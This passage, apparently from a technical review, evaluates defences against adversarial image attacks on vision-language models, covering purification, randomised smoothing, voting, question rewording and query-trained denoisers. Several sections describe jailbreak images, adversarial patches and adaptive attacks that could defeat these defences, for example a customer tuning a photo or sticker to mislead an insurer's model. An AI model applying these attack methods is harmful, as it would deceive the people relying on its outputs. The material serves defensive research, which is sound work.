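| BLIP, BSA | 61.83% | 50.38% | 64.12% | 56.49% |
| BLIP, Transfer | 53.54% | 74.80% | 88.98% | 82.68% |
| BLIP-2, BARD | 23.14% | 52.89% | 64.46% | 65.29% |
| BLIP-2, Transfer | 37.09% | 36.42% | 39.07% | 41.06% |
| MiniGPT-4, BARD | 33.88% | 71.90% | 71.90% | 76.03% |
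| MiniGPT-4, Transfer | 66.89% | 76.82% | 74.83% | 74.83% |

This is the more informative experiment. It supports the purifier on BLIP, where the purifier beat DiffPure by about 14 points under three attacks it had not seen in training. On MiniGPT-4, the purifier was no better than DiffPure. Zhu and colleagues give no clean VQA accuracy for any of the models, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy the purifier restored.

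The CoDefend paper presents the complete removal of targeted attacks as an advantage of its method, since the attack success rate fell to 0% in every targeted test, but DiffPure also reached 0% in all of them. The paper also states that CoDefend's caption scores exceed DiffPure's by 3.6% to 6.8% in the first experiment, but its table shows leads of 0.3% to 10.5%. For BLIP-2 under BARD, the full system's caption score is 70.42 in the text and 74.56 in the table.

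The results on clean images favour CoDefend more consistently. The full system lowered caption scores by 4.3% on BLIP, 5.7% on BLIP-2 and 4.2% on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 9.7%, 14.9% and 16.5% for DiffPure. Nearly all of CoDefend's loss comes from the purifier, which scores almost the same without the prefix. However, DiffPure ran at its standard ImageNet setting, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that a lower noise level would have narrowed the gap. Zhu and colleagues did not compare CoDefend with DiffCAP or test it on questions about text in pictures.

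### CoDefend's text prefix

The second part of CoDefend puts a short piece of text in front of the user's question. Zhu and colleagues first searched for prefixes $p$ that make an open model $B$ answer a question $q$ correctly about a cleaned image:

$$p_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{p} \; L_{\text{CE}}\big(B(\hat{x}_{\text{clean}};\, p \oplus q),\, y_{\text{true}}\big).$$

Here $\oplus$ joins two texts, $\hat{x}_{\text{clean}}$ is the cleaned image, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the correct answer. The search used HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose which token to replace, and kept several candidates in each round. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, an open language model, on the resulting examples to write prefixes for new questions. At run time, the wrapper sends the protected model the cleaned image, the prefix and the question in one call.

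The description of the prefix writer is inconsistent. The algorithm gives it both the question and the cleaned image, but the training loss and the instruction template contain only the question, and LLaMA-2 7B cannot take images. It therefore most likely writes the same kind of prefix whether or not the image was attacked. If so, the gain in the first experiment might come from better prompting, which could raise accuracy on clean images just as much. Testing the prefix on questions about clean images would settle this, but Zhu and colleagues report clean-image results only for captioning.

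The prefix often lowered accuracy on attacks that the purifier had not seen. Under VLAttack, adding it to the purifier reduced BLIP's accuracy from 58.82% to 50.42%, the same as with no defence. Under BSA, it reduced accuracy from 64.12% to 56.49%, which is worse than with no defence. On this evidence, a defender using CoDefend would do better to leave the prefix out.

The choice of test models makes even the favourable results hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues optimised the prefixes with gradients from BLIP and BLIP-2, which are also among the protected models, so when protecting those two models the text defence had information that a black-box defender would not have. MiniGPT-4 is the only protected model in the VQA tests that was not used in the search, although it reuses BLIP-2's image encoder. The prefix made no difference to its VQA accuracy in three of four comparisons and added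 about five correct answers out of 121 in the fourth.

The threat model allows the defender a limited number of queries, but CoDefend uses none in training. It learns only from attacked images and open models, which makes it a surrogate-based defence. This makes it cheap to build, and the insurer doesn't have to retrain it when a provider replaces its model. However, its training does not adjust to the errors of the model it is supposed to protect.

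Zhu and colleagues also don't report testing their defence against an adaptive attack. A customer who learned of the defence could follow the published recipe to fine-tune his own copy of InstructPix2Pix, then optimise photographs through it so that they still work as attacks after purification. Given the attacks on DiffPure, there is little reason to expect the purifier to withstand this.

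## Asking several times and combining the answers

A wrapper can send the protected model several versions of the same request and combine the replies. It needs only the text of each reply, so it works with commercial interfaces that withhold log probabilities, and the simplest forms need no training. Each answer takes ten, a hundred or more calls instead of one.

Voting helps only if the attack fails on most of the versions. Suppose each version has a 30% chance of fooling the model, independently of the others. With eleven versions, the attacker wins the vote only 8% of the time. If the chance is 60% instead, the attacker wins 75% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer is already ahead, so the versions have to differ enough to break the attack in most of them. To vary them, defenders have tried adding noise to the image and rewording the question.

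### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing sends many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer. Its main attraction is a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest version of this guarantee for image classifiers. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer $A$ to a noisy copy. The majority answer then stays $A$ for every change $\delta$ to the image that satisfies

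$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to colour values, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $R$ is called the certified radius. Fu and colleagues support DiffCAP with a theorem of the same form.

The proof rests on how much two clouds of noisy images overlap. An attack moves the whole cloud by $\delta$, and if that shift is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds contain mostly the same images. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes to a given shift. It separates its answers with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and even then the share of votes for $A$ is

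$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 93.3\%$, a shift of length 0.25 leaves at least 69% of the votes with $A$, and a shift of 0.375 can reduce $A$'s share to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can derive a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The theorem suits a defender with query access because it assumes nothing about the classifier. The guarantee holds even if the model's answers vary randomly, as they can when a commercial interface enforces a temperature of 1. It also holds if the provider resizes the noisy image, because the resizing counts as part of the classifier.

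The guarantee applies even though the wrapper has only the upload and never the customer's original photograph. If the certified radius around the upload is $R$ and the original lies within that distance, both get the same majority answer. That answer can still be wrong, because the guarantee holds whether or not the model answers correctly on the original.

### What a limited number of calls can certify

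The defender has to estimate $p_A$ from a limited number of votes. If all $n$ votes agree, the lower bound at confidence $1-\alpha$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. The table gives the result at 99.9% confidence with $\sigma = 0.25$. The costs are for images of LLaVA's size at the Claude Opus 5.5 price given earlier.

| Calls, all in agreement | Lower bound on the winning share | Certified radius | Image cost per answer |
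|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | under 0.001 | under 1 cent |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.375 | 6 cents |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 58 cents |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 | $5.75 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 | $57.50 |

These are the best possible cases. Five dissenting votes out of 100 reduce the radius from 0.375 to about 0.25.

Ordinary attacks lie far outside all of these radii. Changing each of the 338,688 colour values in a 336-by-336-pixel image by 8/255 produces a change of length

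$$\sqrt{338{,}688} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 18.3.$$

A radius of 0.62 covers a change of about a quarter of one colour step to every value in the image, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. If the change is concentrated in one place, the radius covers eight steps on about 385 values. To certify a length of 18.3 with 1,000 unanimous votes, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation more than seven times the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate stronger noise, but this doesn't solve the problem because the length of an attack that changes every value grows at the same rate.

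Even the noise in the table is strong. A $\sigma$ of 0.25 is 64 colour steps, more than twice the spread of the noise that lowered CLIP's clean accuracy by over ten points in the earlier classifier test. Although Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifier on noisy images, it got only 67% of clean images right at this noise level, and was both right and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49%. The insurer cannot train a commercial model on noisy images, but it could put a trained denoiser in front of the model.

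A defender who wants a dependable majority, without a certified radius, needs fewer calls. Cohen and colleagues' procedure returns the leading answer only if a statistical test rules out a tie with the runner-up, and abstains otherwise. At 99.9% confidence, the test requires at least eleven votes, even if they are unanimous. Their ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 4% when it used 1,000. An attacker can cause abstentions by pushing the votes close to a tie. The insurer could tolerate this because it would send those claims to a human handler.

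### Turning replies into votes

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so its votes are easy to count. Free text has no such list. Two accurate captions of one photograph seldom match word for word, and every noisy copy might get a caption of its own. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, describe three ways to reduce replies to classes:

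- A second model, acting as judge, labels each reply harmful or harmless.
- The protected model has to choose from a fixed list, such as the commands that a robot accepts.
- A judge model groups replies that have the same meaning, and the largest group wins.

All three work with query access only. The fixed list would suit the insurer, which could ask for one of four damage grades instead of a description.

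A judge makes mistakes, and these affect the count. If it is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ whichever class the reply belongs to, the share of votes it reports, $q$, and the true share, $p$, are related by

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the reported share $q$ is 90% and the error rate $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the true share is 94.4%. These errors pull the reported share towards one half, so a defender who ignores them underestimates the radius, which is safe. Seferis and colleagues prove this for any error rate below one half.

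The proof requires errors to be equally likely in both directions. A safety judge might instead miss a fifth of harmful replies and never flag a harmless one. If 55% of replies were harmful, this judge would label 56% of all replies harmless. With enough votes, the wrapper would then certify the wrong class.

Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6 with harmful requests, noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and the open model Gemma 2 as judge. With 100 noisy copies, the radius was on average about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and about half of that with 10,000. A defender who runs the model can save time by processing many copies in parallel. On four A100 processors, 50 copies took about 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38 seconds. The method could not certify any radius for one of the requests they plot, because the model mostly gave harmful replies to the noisy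 images.

They describe the result as a provable defence against recent jailbreak attacks. But at this noise level, even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about 1.6, so the proof covers only attacks much smaller than those that change every colour value by several steps.

### Certified methods that need the encoder

Some certified methods for these models smooth the encoder's vectors instead of the final answers. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the vectors of many noisy copies and prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity between attacked and clean features. One guarantee can then serve several tasks without anyone sorting replies into classes. However, the defender needs access to the encoder, so the insurer could not use this method with a commercial model. Earlier methods Xia and colleagues list rely on cached results or specially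 learned prompts for CLIP-style classifiers.

The radii are again small. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy samples per image and added a trained denoiser and a trained network that corrects the features. The average radius was between 0.25 and 0.51, depending on the encoder and the noise. Within this radius the method guarantees a similarity of at least 0.5, which does not by itself determine what a language model will write.

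They also attacked the smoothed encoders directly, which shows how far protection extends beyond the certified radius. With CLIP and the stronger noise, 98.0% of images kept a similarity above 0.5 under an attack of length 2, but only 58.2% did at length 4 and 5.4% at length 8. The real protection therefore extended several times further than the certified radius, but it had nearly disappeared well before the length of an ordinary attack at 8/255. Unlike an ordinary attacker, this one could concentrate the changes wherever they did the most harm.

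### Voting without a certificate

A defender who gives up the proof can take a vote over the model's replies to about ten copies of the image. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sends the protected model the original image and nine copies with added Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.1$. A small language model turns each reply into a vector, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups. SmoothGuard then returns the reply whose vector is closest to the centre of the larger group.

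Su and colleagues attacked each model with one adversarial image, optimised in advance to make the model comply with unsafe requests in general. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SmoothGuard lowered the average attack success rate over seven kinds of request from 41.4% to 23.5%. The rate fell from 51.3% to 16.9% for fraud, but only from 54.1% to 45.9% for sexual content. The attack rarely succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL-7B even without SmoothGuard, which lowered the average rate from 3.5% to 1.8%.

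Su and colleagues give no result for a single noisy copy, which would need a tenth of the queries, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the vote from that of the noise. They also don't report an adaptive attack. An attacker who used EOT to optimise an image over noisy copies could get the reply he wants from a majority of the ten, and the wrapper would then return one of those replies.

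SmoothVLM uses voting to defend against adversarial patches, which are small areas of an image that the attacker can change as much as he likes. The dishonest customer could create one with a printed sticker on the car door. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these patches often stop working when some of their pixels are blackened. Since the defender does not know where the patch is, SmoothVLM makes several copies of the image and blackens random pixels across each one. It then takes a majority vote across the replies on whether the attack succeeded, and returns a reply from the winning side.

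Sun and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 with 300 images whose attacks had all succeeded on the undefended model. With ten copies, the attack success rate fell below 5%. The replies matched the meaning of the reply to the unattacked image in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases.

They also give a formula for the probability that the vote defeats the attack. If each of $N$ masked copies defeats it with probability $a$, the whole system does so with probability

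$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} a^t (1-a)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $a = 0.8$, the vote defeats the patch 99.4% of the time. The formula is sound, but the value of $a$ depends on how badly masking disrupts the patch. Sun and colleagues assume a minimum for this disruption, based on attacks they had tried. If an attacker made a patch that survived masking more often, so that $a$ was 0.4, the vote would defeat it only 37% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' radius needs no such assumption, because it covers every attack of the stated size.

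To check the assumption, Sun and colleagues used EOT to optimise patches over random masks, and these patches almost always failed. They suggest that random masking makes it too hard to optimise a patch that must control a whole sequence of words. However, the optimisation never reached the loss they say a working attack needs, so a better-resourced attacker might still succeed.

SmoothVLM is also hard to use in practice because its judge checks whether a reply matches the text the attacker wanted, which a defender does not know in ordinary use. A general safety classifier could replace the judge against jailbreaks, but the insurer would have to vote on something else, such as the damage grade. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to small changes spread over the whole image.

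### Rewording and splitting the question

An attacker who uses the model's gradients tunes the image to both the model and the question, because the loss depends on both. Changing the question might therefore spoil the attack without any change to the image. *PDA* uses this idea in a defence called Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation.

A helper model, GPT-4.1-mini, first rewrites the user's question in five ways. It then splits each version into three simpler questions about single facts, such as whether an object is present or what colour it is. The helper never receives the image, so the attack cannot influence the questions. The protected model answers all 15 questions. The helper combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the five results decides the final answer. For captions, the wrapper uses two rewordings with five simple questions each, and the helper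 writes the final text.

In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows a T-shirt, but the attack made the model choose "jeans" when asked whether the main object was a T-shirt or jeans. The wrapper reworded the question in five ways, such as whether the picture showed upper or lower body wear, or whether the chest or leg area dominated. Four versions produced the T-shirt answer. The fifth, which offered "cotton shirt" and "denim jeans", still produced the wrong one.

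The other example shows a black and white cat in a green bowl, which the attacked model described as a black cat in a blue plastic bowl. When asked separately, it correctly identified the cat as black and white and the bowl as green. The final caption, "A black and white cat is laying in a bowl", corrected the cat's colour but left out the bowl's.

*PDA* tests the defence mainly on LLaVA-1.5-7B, against PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255. The general questions come from VQAv2. ImageNet-D contains generated pictures of everyday objects, designed to be hard to recognise. The table compares PDA with other methods that repeat or alter requests, and with FARE, the adversarially trained encoder.

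| Defence | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| SmoothLLM, patch version | 86.4% | 45.4% | 63.2% | 26.1% |
| SemanticSmooth, summaries | 84.6% | 45.6% | 61.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-consistency | – | 49% | – | 32% |
| JPEG | – | 68% | – | 51% |
| Random augmentation | – | 70% | – | 55% |
| FARE (needs the weights) | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
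| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| JPEG and PDA | – | 77% | – | 61% |
| Random augmentation and PDA | – | 80% | – | 67% |

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence against text jailbreaks, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the answers. It had almost no effect here, as expected, because the attack was in the image. SemanticSmooth, which votes over rewritten or summarised prompts, did little better. Self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and takes a vote, added only 4.5 points on VQAv2. Since repetition alone achieves little, most of PDA's gain must come from changing the questions.

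PDA helped much less with captions. The attack lowered the similarity between the model's captions and the reference descriptions from 0.858 to 0.753. PDA raised it to 0.774, compared with 0.806 for FARE.

PDA was also tested against attackers who expect it. They used EOT to optimise the image over many rewordings of the question, many ways of splitting it, or both. Accuracy fell from 75% under ordinary PGD to between 70% and 74% on VQAv2, and from 57% to between 53% and 55% on ImageNet-D. On VQAv2, accuracy was 70% under the attack over splits alone but 74% under the attack over both rewordings and splits. The combined attack models the defence most fully, so its weaker effect suggests that the optimisation was not finding the most damaging images.

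The test on commercial models used attack images optimised on LLaVA. On VQAv2, PDA raised accuracy on these images from 81% to 90% for GPT-5, from 82% to 88% for Claude and from 76% to 86% for Gemini. On ImageNet-D, it raised accuracy from 67% to 76% for GPT-5, from 61% to 70% for Claude and from 67% to 72% for Gemini. The comparison has no scores on clean images, so it doesn't show whether the attack had lowered the models' accuracy. It may not have, because attacks made on a single surrogate tend to transfer poorly.

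### The cost of fifteen questions

The full version of PDA makes 15 calls to the protected model for each answer and, by the paper's formula, 22 to the helper. It took 15.5 seconds per image on ImageNet-D with LLaVA-1.5-13B, while the undefended model took 4.5. For 1000-by-1000-pixel photographs at the Claude Opus 5.5 price, the images alone would cost the insurer about 8 cents per claim instead of half a cent.

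Some versions reduce computation by skipping the splitting step. The lightest votes over the answers to five reworded multiple-choice questions, which took 5.5 seconds. In a separate comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised accuracy under attack from 26.8% to 57.0% on ImageNet-D, matching the full version's result in the main test. On VQAv2 it raised accuracy only from 47.2% to 58.4%. A version in which the helper reviews the model's reasons for each answer reached 65.2% on VQAv2 and took 10.5 seconds.

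The gain also varies between models. On VQAv2, the three cheaper versions raised DeepSeek-VL's accuracy by three to five points and InternVL3's by three to six. Ovis2 answered 88.0% of attacked questions correctly without a defence and between 87.4% and 89.8% with one.

Using more than five rewordings did not help. On ImageNet-D with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version that reviews the model's reasons scored 49.2% with three rewordings, 53.2% with five and 52.2% with nine. If the errors were independent and most rewordings produced the right answer, accuracy would keep rising with the number of votes. The errors are probably not independent, because every answer comes from the same attacked image.

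### How much of the gain is protection

Compressing each image as a JPEG provides most of the same benefit with one call per answer instead of 15. It gains 23.5 points on VQAv2, compared with 31 for PDA, and 26 points on ImageNet-D, compared with 32. Combining PDA with random augmentation of the image gave the best results in the table, at least ten points above random augmentation alone, so a defender who can make the extra calls should alter both the image and the question.

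Some of PDA's gain under attack on ImageNet-D reflects a general improvement in accuracy, since PDA also raised accuracy on clean images from 62.5% to 75.8%. This does not explain the whole gain, because accuracy under attack also rose as a share of clean accuracy, from 40% to 75%. On VQAv2, the gain under attack was almost as large, although clean accuracy hardly changed.

The format of the ImageNet-D questions raises a further doubt. Every example in the paper offers two options. If the whole test does, guessing would score 50%, not much less than PDA's 57.0% under attack. The correct option also comes first in all five examples that show PDA choosing between objects. If the order were random and did not affect the result, this would happen once in 32 times. The reworded questions label the options A and B, so unless the options are shuffled, a model that favours A would seem more robust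 than it is.

The results under weaker attacks are less encouraging. *PDA* also tests three attacks that do not use the target's gradients. Under these, the model scored 56% to 61% on ImageNet-D without the defense and 61% to 64% with it. Assuming the model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, as in the main test, the attacks lowered the undefended model's score by 1.5 to 6.5 points and the defended model's by about 12 to 15, so the defended model stayed ahead only because it scored higher without an attack.

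### Stronger attacks and simpler prompt changes

The main attack on PDA was weak. When the budget rose to 8/255, undefended LLaVA still answered 39% of VQAv2 questions correctly. In Malik and colleagues' tests at the same budget, it answered none correctly under APGD-Ensemble. The two studies' clean scores for undefended LLaVA are about 11 points apart, so their question sets or scoring must differ, but that gap is too small to explain the difference between 39% and zero.

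Malik and colleagues tried four prompt changes, all simpler than PDA's, and got only marginal gains under APGD-Ensemble. Two added a warning that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarial. The other two put a random string of characters or a random sentence before the question. These changes helped more on models with adversarially trained encoders, which suggests that wording is useful mainly when the visual features are still largely intact.

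The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that told models to ignore the image during a jailbreak. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of the harmful requests without the instruction, 14.3% with it and 22.2% with a more emphatic version. But on Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction did better than the paper's defences built from the model's internal activations.

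None of this refutes PDA, since Malik and colleagues did not split questions or take votes. An attack tuned to one question may well fail on 15 different ones, but CroPA and the transfer attacks that match image features show that an attacker doesn't have to tune the image to any one question. If the dishonest customer's photograph produces the features of a crushed car, simple questions about the bonnet, the windscreen and the doors may all get answers that fit a crushed car, and those answers will win the vote.

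A direct comparison could settle the matter by testing PDA, the four simple prompt changes, and the original question asked 15 times on the same images and model, such as the 500 images per dataset and the LLaVA-1.5-7B that Malik and colleagues used. Each defence would face APGD-Ensemble at a budget that reduces the undefended model's score to zero. Against PDA, the attacker would optimise over fresh rewordings and simple questions at every step, with several reference answers, and would keep attacking each image until PDA's final answer was wrong. A second attack would ignore the question and change the image so that its features match those of a picture with a different answer.

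If PDA kept most of its 75% on VQAv2 while the simple changes stayed near zero, the advantage would come from splitting and voting. If PDA also fell close to zero, its published advantage would come mainly from the weaker attack. Running the same questions on clean images, with the options shuffled, would show how much of any remaining gain came from ordinary accuracy.

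## Training a defence from the model's answers alone

Noise, filters, purifiers and votes work the same way whichever model they protect. A defender who can query the model while building the defence could instead train part of the wrapper on the model's answers, so that it corrects that model's particular mistakes. Training normally needs gradients, which some researchers estimate from many queries. Others train a component that writes text, which can improve from a simple score for each reply.

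### Denoised smoothing

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) wanted to use randomised smoothing with image classifiers not trained on noisy images. Such classifiers make many mistakes under heavy noise, so a vote over noisy copies of the image is unreliable. Denoised smoothing puts a trained denoiser $D$ in front of the frozen classifier $f$. It adds noise to each copy, cleans it with $D$, classifies it with $f$ and counts the votes. The certificate still holds because the proof treats $D$ and $f$ together as one classifier.

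The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|D_\theta(x+\epsilon) - x\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(D_\theta(x+\epsilon)),\, f(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $\theta$ is the denoiser's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term measures the squared error between the pixels of the cleaned image and those of the original. The second, called the stability loss, measures how far the classifier's output on the cleaned image is from its output on the original. Without it, the denoiser may blur a small detail that adds little to the squared error but decides the class.

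To reduce the loss, the defender needs its derivative with respect to $\theta$. Writing $z = D_\theta(x+\epsilon)$ for the cleaned picture, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = \Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_z L.$$

The first factor comes from the denoiser, which the defender owns. For the stability loss, the second factor depends on how the classifier's output responds to each pixel, and computing it requires backpropagating through $f$. The pixel loss does not involve $f$, so the defender can train on it without any queries.

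Closed models do not expose their gradients, so Salman and colleagues took gradients from surrogate classifiers. They used the resulting defence to protect the image classification services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, with 100 noisy copies of each image. Zhang and colleagues posed the black-box defence problem in 2022. They ruled out surrogates and estimated the gradients from queries.

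### Two ways to estimate the gradient

The random-direction estimate is a close relative of SPSA, which a query attacker can use to alter an image:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{d}{\mu}\Big[L(z+\mu u_i) - L(z)\Big]u_i.$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in $z$, each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1, $\mu$ is a small step and $q$ is the number of directions tried. The estimate is right on average, but its expected squared error is $(d-1)/q$ times the squared length of the true gradient if the loss is nearly linear over a step of size $\mu$.

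A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so with 192 directions the ratio of values to directions is 16, and the error is typically four times as long as the gradient. For an image of LLaVA's size, the same 192 directions would give an error about 42 times as long.

The coordinate-wise estimate changes one value at a time:

$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{L(z+\mu e_i) - L(z)}{\mu}\, e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for the $i$-th value and 0 for all the others. This removes the random error and leaves only a small one from the size of the step. But it takes one call for every value, plus one for the unchanged picture. That comes to 3,073 calls for a single CIFAR-10 picture and 338,689 for a single LLaVA-sized image.

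Zhang and colleagues first applied the random-direction estimate directly to denoised smoothing, with 192 directions and a CIFAR-10 classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius above a given size. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 5.06%, compared with 30.22% for a denoiser trained with exact gradients. For an image as small as those in CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by about 2.3 colour steps.

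### ZO-AE-DS: cutting 3,072 dimensions to 192

Their solution, ZO-AE-DS, estimates the gradient in a smaller space. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them. For CIFAR-10, the list has 192 numbers. Training goes as follows:

1. The defender trains the autoencoder to reproduce ordinary pictures. This uses exact gradients and no queries.
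2. The defender freezes the decoder and treats it and the protected model as one black box, $f'(v) = f(\mathrm{Dec}(v))$, whose input $v$ has only 192 values.
3. A noisy training picture goes through the denoiser and the encoder to give $v$.
4. The defender changes each of the 192 values in turn, decodes the result, queries the model and records the change in the loss. These changes form the gradient estimate $a$.
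5. Holding $a$ fixed, the defender computes the ordinary gradient of $a^\top \mathrm{Enc}(D_\theta(x+\epsilon))$ and uses it to update the denoiser and the encoder.

The last step works because differentiating that product gives the chain-rule expression above, with $a$ in place of the factor the defender could not compute. The product is a single number, so standard software can differentiate it without storing a large matrix.

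The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the smoothed classifiers. The column for radius 0 shows how many clean images they get right.

| Training method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate, 192 random directions | 44.81% | 19.16% | 5.06% | 0.30% |
| Autoencoder, 20 random directions | 42.72% | 29.57% | 17.85% | 8.52% |
| Autoencoder, 192 random directions | 63.13% | 45.69% | 27.84% | 10.89% |
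| Autoencoder, all 192 coordinates | 72.23% | 54.87% | 35.50% | 16.37% |
| Exact gradients, no autoencoder | 71.80% | 51.74% | 30.22% | 11.87% |
| Exact gradients with autoencoder | 75.97% | 59.12% | 38.50% | 18.18% |

Reducing the dimension matters more than adding queries. With the autoencoder, 20 random directions certified three times as many images at radius 0.5 as 192 directions did without it. In the reduced 192-dimensional space, the coordinate-wise estimate needs about as many queries as 192 random directions but avoids their random error. This explains its lead of nearly eight points.

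With exact gradients, the same design reached 38.50%, so estimating the gradient lowered the result by three points. The autoencoder itself smooths the picture, so the 35.50% does not mean that estimated gradients are better than exact ones. The denoiser was trained from scratch, and starting from one already trained on the pixel loss gave only 26.26%. Zhang and colleagues think this start left the training stuck in a poor solution.

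The accuracy lost to compression is clear with larger pictures. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the autoencoder reduced about 150,000 values to 1,152. A denoiser trained with exact gradients and no autoencoder certified 68.87% of images at radius 0.5. Adding the autoencoder lowered this to 53.60%, and estimating the gradients lowered it to 43.13%. Clean accuracy fell from 89.33% to 71.07% and then to 63.60%. Most of the loss came from the compression, and more queries cannot recover it. Ten broad classes can still be told apart fairly well after compression, but a number plate in a full-size photograph would probably become unreadable.

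### The UNet follow-up and later work

Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023) kept the zeroth-order training but used a UNet as the denoiser in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*. A UNet shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again. Direct connections carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. They also added two terms to the loss, one for the similarity of the model's outputs on clean and denoised pictures and one for the similarity of its features across whole groups of pictures.

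On CIFAR-10, their version with an autoencoder certified 42.90% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 33.21% for their own run of ZO-AE-DS. The UNet helped even more without an autoencoder, raising certified accuracy from 5.01% to 38.31%. On STL-10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels, the version with an autoencoder raised certified accuracy from 26.10% to 47.31%.

Some of these gains are hard to interpret. The group term raised clean accuracy from 73.21% to 79.87%, but it compares the model's "features", which query access would not supply if they are internal. The results also don't improve steadily with more queries. At radius 0.75, the autoencoder version certified 30.23% of CIFAR-10 images with 20 queries, 30.22% with 100 and only 23.21% with 192. Better gradient estimates from more queries should not make the defence worse, so chance or some other difference between the runs probably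 affected the comparison.

A defender can also use the queries to copy the model. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses model stealing to train a surrogate and generate synthetic pictures. It then trains an image cleaner so that the surrogate produces similar features for cleaned and original pictures. All later gradients come from the surrogate, so the defender needs queries only while copying the model. Later black-box work has continued to use small classifiers. For example, *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) uses CIFAR-10 to test a filter that forwards a picture only if it passes certification with 1,000 noisy samples.

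A ready-made diffusion model may remove the need to train the denoiser through the classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used one as the denoiser in denoised smoothing. The diffusion model certified more images than Salman and colleagues' custom denoisers on ImageNet at radii up to 2, and on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 0.5. One drawback, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), is that denoising in many steps accumulates errors that move the result away from the clean picture. Still, anyone proposing to train a denoiser from the model's answers now has to show that it beats a ready-made one.

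### The query bill

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At 192 queries per image, one pass through them, called an epoch, takes 9.6 million queries. Zhang and colleagues trained for 600 epochs, or about 5.8 billion queries.

Suppose a thousand calls cost $0.58, which is what Claude Opus 5.5 charges for a thousand images of LLaVA's input size, excluding text. One epoch would then cost about $5,500 and the full training about $3.3 million. With photographs of 1000 by 1000 pixels, the same number of calls would cost about $30 million. The UNet method's coordinate-wise formula changes each value both up and down, which doubles the number of calls.

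Time is as big an obstacle as money. Zhang and colleagues could finish an epoch in about 29 minutes because the classifier ran on their own graphics processor and answered about 5,500 queries a second. At 100 calls a second, which may exceed a customer's rate limit, 5.8 billion calls would take nearly two years.

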